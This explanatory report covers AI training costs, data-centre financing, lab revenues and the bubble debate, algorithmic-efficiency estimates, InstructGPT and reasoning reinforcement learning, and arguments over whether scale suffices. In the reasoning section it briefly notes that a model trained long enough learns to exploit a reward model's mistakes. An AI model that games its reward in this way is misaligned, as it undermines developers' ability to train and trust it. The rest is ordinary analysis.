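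Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. From 2016 to 2023, the cost of hardware depreciation and electricity for a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices and on purchase prices both grew 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is more reliable than the individual cost estimates, since the rental method gives figures about twice as high on average. The cost of Google's chips is partly a guess because Google does not sell them. When models trained on those chips are excluded, growth is about threefold a year.

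Each dollar bought roughly 1.7 times as much computation as it had the year before, but training compute grew about fourfold a year, so companies still spent far more.

Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI machines grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to early 2025. Part of the difference is probably due to government supercomputers such as Summit, which were already very large in 2019 but were not training the largest models. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. Colossus therefore cost about 29 times the estimated price of GPT-3's cluster and is about 160 times as fast.

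Nobody has published a cost for GPT-6 Astra. If each of its 100,000 chips cost as much as those in Colossus, the hardware cost $3.5 billion and lost about $340 million in value over a 109-day run. The newer chips probably cost more, although training with 8-bit numbers would have halved the length of the run. If training costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would have reached about $860 million by September 2026. So the cost of the largest known run may have fallen below its old trend, as its compute did.

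### Where the money has come from since 2020

Cloud companies have continued to fund their own customers, as Microsoft did in 2019. In April 2026, Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic, including $5 billion upfront, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service. These deals give Amazon a stake in a guaranteed customer and let Anthropic use machines it doesn't have to build.

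In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its cloud supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from accounts that OpenAI has not filed publicly, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

Chip makers have also invested in their customers. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Such an arrangement resembles a discount, because the customer gets cash that helps it buy chips and the seller gets shares that may not be worth what it paid. If the customer fails, the seller loses the investment and the future sales.

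Stargate was an attempt to bring in more investors. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced it in January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, about 70 times the hardware cost of Colossus. They would start with $100 billion and still had to find much of the rest. Pilz and colleagues cite Stargate as a sign that companies could afford the much larger machines their trends imply, but the funding gap makes it a weak one.

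Most of the building depends on four companies with large businesses outside AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). For the whole year they expect to spend $720–740 billion:

- Amazon about $220 billion
- Google $195–205 billion
- Microsoft about $170 billion
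- Meta $135–145 billion

These totals include ordinary cloud computing and warehouses, and much of the AI equipment answers users' questions instead of training models.

The four companies could once pay for their data centres with profits from advertising, software and shopping. By October 2026, the five largest technology companies were spending more than their operations brought in, according to Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026). They are increasingly borrowing and selling shares, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

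Laboratories can also lease chips. Augment describes a reported lease of about $36 billion for Anthropic that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. In a typical lease of this kind, a separate company borrows money to buy the chips and the laboratory must pay to use them, so the loan does not appear among the laboratory's debts.

### What the laboratories earn

AI laboratories now earn significant revenue from sales. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the two largest independent laboratories. The table adds Anthropic's second-quarter revenue from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and its second-quarter profit from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

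| | Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Second | $6.7 billion | –$10.1 billion (adjusted) |
| OpenAI | Third | $10.0 billion | –$10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | Second | $11.6 billion | $0.97 billion |
| Anthropic | Third | $17.0 billion | –$0.57 billion |

The gap between them is wider than the last column shows. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15%, which would be a profit of about $2.5 billion. Revenue is harder to compare because Anthropic counts the full sale when a cloud company sells access to Claude, while OpenAI counts only the part it keeps from some similar sales.

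OpenAI's loss grew more slowly than its revenue. The company lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. These are accounting losses, and the cash it used up may have been different.

Anthropic's filing for its public offering gives much more detail. Tully reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. In late 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning more than two dollars. The filing also shows an $80 billion loss for the half-year, mostly from notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. Accounting rules treat a rise in the notes' value as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

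Investors have supplied even more money than customers. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May and a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. That beat the $75 billion SpaceX, now xAI's owner, raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off going public until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

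Anthropic needs the money to meet its spending commitments. Its October filing listed seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion. About 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the machines. An amended filing a week later put total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion. That total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Microsoft carried the risk of owning GPT-3's cluster, but contracts like these move much of that risk to the laboratory.

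### Whether the spending is a bubble

People who call the spending a bubble think companies are building far more than customers will ever pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The four largest builders expect to spend nearly seven times that annual figure in 2026. These builders also have other AI customers and products of their own, and the buildings will last for years, but the chips lose value quickly, so someone has to earn a great deal from them soon.

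Some of the demand also comes from the companies that supply the machines. When a cloud company invests in a laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on that company's computing, the cloud company's sales rise without any new money from outside. Amazon's $25 billion can cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's $100 billion commitment, so paying customers or other investors must supply the rest. But a fall in investment would hurt the laboratories and also reduce the cloud companies' sales.

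The businesses paying for the data centres have also slowed. InternetUA reports that Amazon's advertising sales grew 11% in the third quarter, the slowest growth since it began publishing the figures in 2022. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after reporting its own results. Investors had another reason to worry in October, when OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. Landymore (2026) says in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that this fuelled talk of a bubble. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, so the revision did not mean OpenAI had lost customers. More worryingly for OpenAI, the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune.

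Defenders of the spending reply that demand for computing exceeds supply. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure grew 48% in the September quarter, to $33.2 billion. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Anthropic was so short of machines that it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and Rijo attributes its swing from profit to loss to that spending.

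A shortage is good evidence that existing machines are in use, but weaker evidence that they will pay for themselves, because a laboratory can increase demand by selling below cost. OpenAI's third-quarter recovery came partly from what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts. If its models had become cheaper to run, OpenAI could lower prices and still make more on each answer. If not, investors were covering part of the cost of serving its customers.

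The rental price of older chips is among the best evidence that could settle the argument, because owners can charge well for a three-year-old chip only if demand exceeds supply. If that price fell much faster than 28% a year, it would mean the owners had overestimated what their machines were worth. Cloud companies could also publish how much of their growth comes from laboratories they have invested in. For the laboratories, the test is whether revenue stays ahead of compute costs as the new contracts begin.

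Anthropic's commitments show how much depends on revenue growth. If it pays the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it will spend about $90 billion a year. To keep earning about two dollars for each dollar spent on compute, it would need about $186 billion in annual revenue, up from an annualized $68 billion in the third quarter. Revenue would reach that level in about eight months if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but would take more than two and a half years at 10% a quarter.

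## How much of the progress came from scale and how much from better methods

AI companies now use thousands of times more compute than OpenAI did in 2020, but they have also learned to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute is twice as efficient.

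### How researchers estimate efficiency

The simplest way to measure the gains from better methods is to choose a performance target and see how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months.

The answer depends heavily on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), a later analysis of image recognition, found a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

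Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of a single target. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and 231 had enough detail to use. They then fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling law in which each year of progress works like extra parameters and extra data:

loss = *A*/(*N* × *g*^*Y*)^α + *B*/(*D* × *h*^*Y*)^β

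*Y* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the factors by which methods improve each year in their use of parameters and data, respectively. Since compute is about 6*ND*, overall efficiency grows by a factor of *g* × *h* a year.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This interval is so wide that the total gain over nine years could be anywhere from about 190-fold to about 17 million-fold.

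Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that methods improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined increase. They also calculated Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each factor over every possible order of adding them. By this measure, scale accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in predictions. It accounts for about 93% of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, which fits Brown and colleagues' description of GPT-3 as mostly a scaled-up GPT-2.

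There are good reasons to distrust the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in the data shows a gain that large, and developers usually introduced new methods and bigger models together, so it is hard for any regression to separate their effects. The method also credits algorithms with gains that came from better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

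### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They replaced the improvements in a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main kind of recurrent network before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, the total gain stayed under 100-fold.

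They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical for notable models in 2023, gave

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Replacing LSTMs with Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Multiplied together before rounding, these factors give a total gain of 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, so someone training a tiny model in 2023 would have gained far less from the same decade of research.

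These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Small errors in the slope of a line fitted to small models made the 2020 scaling laws inaccurate. An earlier version of the study, presented at a 2026 conference, put the total at 6,930.

When a method works better at larger scale, part of the improvement needs both the method and the compute, and there is no natural way to divide that part between them, even with exact numbers. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense Transformers, so algorithmic progress looks either rapid or absent depending on the baseline.

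The effect is smaller over short periods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3. If the company tests the new methods at last year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, and the gain is 2.5. A laboratory that checks every year would therefore get a fairly stable estimate, but laboratories rarely publish such tests.

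Compute also affects which methods researchers discover. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most important past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. An idea that helps only large models can look worthless in a small experiment.

### Better text or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of newer training text from that of newer model designs, which Ho and colleagues could not do. They trained models using combinations of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

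Patel and Han acknowledge that the experiment probably undervalues model design. Many design changes were meant to keep very large runs stable and affordable, which hardly matters at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

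These studies leave out post-training, where OpenAI produced the clearest early evidence that size was not enough. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, since a question on the web may well be followed by more questions. OpenAI trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what the user wanted:

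1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. Some of the prompts came from the contractors and the rest from OpenAI's customers.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer a score, *r*. It learned to make the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B equal to 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).
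3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model in step 1.

Contractors who compared the models' outputs preferred those of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 175-billion-parameter version took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

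The contractors judged which answer was more helpful, not which model had more knowledge. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most of the prompts came from customers already using early InstructGPT models, so the sample may have favoured instructions over other uses. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard tests, though mixing in pretraining text made the drop smaller. The small InstructGPT model used its knowledge better than GPT-3 did but had no more of it, and the larger InstructGPT models performed better still.

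OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, starting from a GPT-3.5 model. The main difference was that its trainers wrote whole conversations for the training data, playing both the user and the assistant.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A reward model only imitates human judgement, and with enough training a language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rewards are more reliable in mathematics and programming because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. This allowed developers to use far more compute on reinforcement learning.

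In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

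The extra reasoning increases inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes about 100 times as much compute as a 100-token answer.

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave a reward for each correct one. The update then depended on how each answer compared with the group:

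advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so it needs to be able to solve some of the problems before training starts.

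DeepSeek first tried this on DeepSeek-V3's pretrained model without any human examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final R1, which also learned from selected examples, scored 79.8%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek later reported that the whole process took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek-V3 had taken, although that figure leaves out failed experiments.

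Pretraining scale still mattered after R1. A 32-billion-parameter model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with similar reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's answers instead. The small model could therefore learn to reason much more easily from a larger model's answers than through its own trial and error.

OpenAI's next model, o3, improved on GPT-4o without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That is a change of method, but it also involved more compute. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much training compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's.

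### How newer models divide their compute

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Developers responded by using more compute for the reinforcement learning that trains these models. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, whereas R1's reinforcement learning used only 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

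Much less is public about 2026 models. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but pointed out that loss does not measure the reinforcement learning stage.

Reinforcement learning also affects how developers pretrain. The model has to write enormous numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, and a smaller model uses less compute to write each one. Patel and Han say that frontier models therefore train on up to 100 times more text than Chinchilla's rule suggests for their size.

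Inference compute varies a lot even between models that perform equally well. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on a broad index of tests in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. The compute each model used can't be calculated from these token counts because neither company has published its model's size.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of pretraining

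In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest chat model, but did not publish the training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, said that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 was not trained to reason at length, so OpenAI's launch results allow a rough comparison with the much smaller reasoning model o3-mini.

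| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table and knew far more facts than either of the other models. The table therefore does not support the conclusion many people drew from GPT-4.5, that pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains. But reasoning training was a much cheaper way to improve performance in mathematics and code. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times GPT-4o's price, and OpenAI withdrew it from the API that July. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A fairer test would have been to give GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same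 reasoning training and compare the results.

Pretraining then improved quickly in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took Pachocki's measurements as confirmation that pretraining still works.

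The loss curve alone can't show whether better methods or more compute caused the sudden change. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks it was both (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the larger clusters it already had. This account is partly guesswork, but it explains the change without assuming that research had become seven times faster.

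### What Google credited for Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of that class. It also beat the steady trend on Google DeepMind's internal index. Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in a heading that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

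Argon is therefore some evidence for scale, from a company with access to its own compute records. But "more compute" could mean a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning or more experiments, and organisational investment could easily produce better methods. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited AI systems that help build their successors. He was speaking about the whole Gemini 4 series, so both explanations may be right.

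### Why there is no single percentage

Researchers can estimate how much each factor contributed to progress fairly well when one factor stays nearly constant. Most of the improvement from the 2018 Transformer to GPT-3 came from scale, because methods changed little. Pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4o and o3, so most of that improvement came from what was done after pretraining. The contributions are harder to separate from GPT-3 to the models of 2026, because the methods, the data and every kind of compute changed together.

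A laboratory could learn more by training its 2020 methods with 2026 compute, and its 2026 methods with 2020 compute. The first run would cost as much as a frontier model and produce a worse one, so no company has much reason to pay for it. Even with both results, the answer would depend on the order of the changes. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a large one. A company that adopts it before scaling up would credit most of the improvement to compute, while one that scales up first would credit much more of it to the method. Shapley values average the credit from both orders, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show what a company would have achieved with only the extra compute or only the new method.

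## The debate over whether scale alone yields general capability

Arguments about whether scale is enough often mix up three claims:

- A larger pretraining run is enough. Given enough parameters and text, a model that predicts the next token will become generally capable.
- More compute of any kind is enough. Developers may also have to spend it on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or images, but they already have the methods they need.
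- Compute is necessary, but so are new ideas. Current methods lack something that more compute won't supply.

Almost nobody defends without qualification the claim that scaling up pretraining is enough to produce general capability. Gwern Branwen, one of the best-known advocates of scaling, argued for it but expected developers to use other methods too. Emily Bender and her co-authors limit their objection to learning from text alone. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Ilya Sutskever all think AI needs new ideas. Rich Sutton, whom supporters of scaling often quote, did not commit to any of these positions.

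### The case for scale

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a general rule from 70 years of AI research:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they began a project.
2. They like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off.
3. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, such programs eventually lost to simpler ones that used more computation, through search or learning.
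4. Researchers should therefore work on general methods that keep improving as computation grows.

This conclusion compares two kinds of method and doesn't imply that the general methods of any particular year are good enough. Someone who thinks AI needs a better way of learning can accept the whole essay. Sutton never mentions language models. He wanted systems that discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model pretrained on human writing arguably contains much of what people have discovered.

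Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) deals with language models directly. Its main argument has five steps:

1. People use logic, knowledge of causes and an understanding of other people when they write, so a perfect predictor of their writing would need these too.
2. Training removes the easy errors first. A random guess costs 8 bits per character, and learning how common each letter is brings the cost down to about 5. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People reach roughly 0.7.
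3. The errors that separate a good model from a person are therefore the ones that take reasoning to fix, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer.
4. Loss falls predictably as models grow, and GPT-3's loss followed the trend.
5. A large enough model should therefore learn to reason, because it has no other way to lower its loss much further.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Branwen calculates that a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. If such a large difference in understanding barely affects the loss, a model might lower its loss just as much by memorising more facts. Branwen admits that the argument did not convince him until he saw GPT-3 learn from its prompt. He had thought that success might require more text than exists, or a different kind of network.

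He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller drop than he thought. He wrote that he didn't know what a further drop would bring.

Branwen called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part" of general intelligence. He imagined later systems combining it with images, video, planning and reinforcement learning, so overall he thinks known methods and enough compute will produce general intelligence.

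### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Branwen expected some abilities to appear abruptly. For example, a model can memorise sums for a while, but at some point learning to add becomes the simpler way to predict them. The sudden improvement at addition between the smaller GPT-3 models and the 13-billion-parameter one seemed to fit this pattern.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

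Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right independently with probability *p* gets an *n*-token answer right with probability *p*ⁿ.

GPT-3 was tested on removing stray symbols from words. If each word took eight steps, the accuracy per step would be the eighth root of the published score.

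| Parameters | Whole word right (measured) | Each step right (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.1% | 42% |
| 350 million | 0.3% | 48% |
| 760 million | 2.2% | 62% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.2% | 67% |
| 2.7 billion | 6.6% | 71% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.0% | 76% |
| 13 billion | 27.3% | 85% |
| 175 billion | 67.2% | 95% |

The measured scores stay near zero for several models and then rise sharply, while the implied accuracy per step rises fairly steadily. The eight steps are an assumption, so the table shows only that steady improvement could produce such a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found more direct evidence in arithmetic. When they gave models from the GPT-3 family partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the suddenness disappeared.

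Users still experience a jump in ability, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The scoring method matters more to a laboratory trying to predict what its next model will do, since partial credit can reveal an ability before it becomes useful. But whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually has little bearing on whether scale is enough, because it can level off or keep improving in either case.

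### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends by it, which usually concerns something outside language. The training text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so they think no amount of it will teach a system meaning.

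Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a hypothetical octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that person's place. It can manage small talk, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar emergency, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

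In "Climbing towards NLU", published in July 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that such problems were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction. Several weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which was such a model, got every two-digit addition problem in its test right.

Jin and Rinard (2023) tested the broader argument in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter Transformer on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five final ones, but none of the steps between them. The trained model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks.

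Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers to work out the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocked it, using only the model's internal numbers. The best classifier averaged about 82% accuracy. Accuracy fell when they changed what the robot's commands meant and retrained the classifier, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot and the classifier wasn't just working out the answer itself.

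Bender and Koller could reply that the starting and final grids gave the model more than form. They had used the term "partial grounding" for a similar case, in which computer code comes with tests that state the expected outputs. That reply is consistent with their principle but makes it much less important, because the web is full of similar text, such as worked sums and code with its output. The argument also stops applying once developers train models on images or let them run code, since Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from such sources.

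Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that rising benchmark scores could lead researchers "down the garden path". Their evidence included tests that BERT passed by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. On one test of reasoning, its score fell to chance once researchers removed the clues. Such results are a good reason to distrust a particular score, but they can't show that every later success depends on similar clues.

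### Reliability and the physical world

Gary Marcus thought GPT-3's erratic mistakes showed a flaw in the method. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling laws describe improvements in prediction, not comprehension. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the kind of symbol manipulation used in algebra and computer code.

Simple mistakes have since become less of a problem. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of Anthropic's latest public model were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and it doesn't mean such errors have disappeared.

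Marcus's preference for symbols has held up better. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning, let GPT-6 Astra write and run code while playing unfamiliar games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, for a maze with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The combination of a neural network and symbols works well, but the model built the symbolic part itself, whereas Marcus had expected researchers to design it in.

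Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. In a 2022 podcast, he gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Later OpenAI models correctly answered that the object would move, which suggests that text contains more everyday physics than he assumed.

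In 2024 Yann LeCun made a broader argument by comparing the data a child sees with the text used to train a large language model. He estimated that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train the model. The comparison counts raw bytes, and most of the bytes in video are repetitive, but it still gives developers a good reason to train on video as well as text. LeCun himself wanted a new kind of network that learns to predict what will happen in the world without predicting every detail.

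He also thought that long answers were bound to fail because errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a model will produce 1,000 tokens without ruining it about once in 23,000 attempts. Reasoning models have undermined this argument. They write thousands of tokens and still solve difficult problems because they can correct earlier mistakes.

### Chollet and the ARC tests

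In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at that task with enough training data. He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that are meant to be new to whoever takes them. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other.

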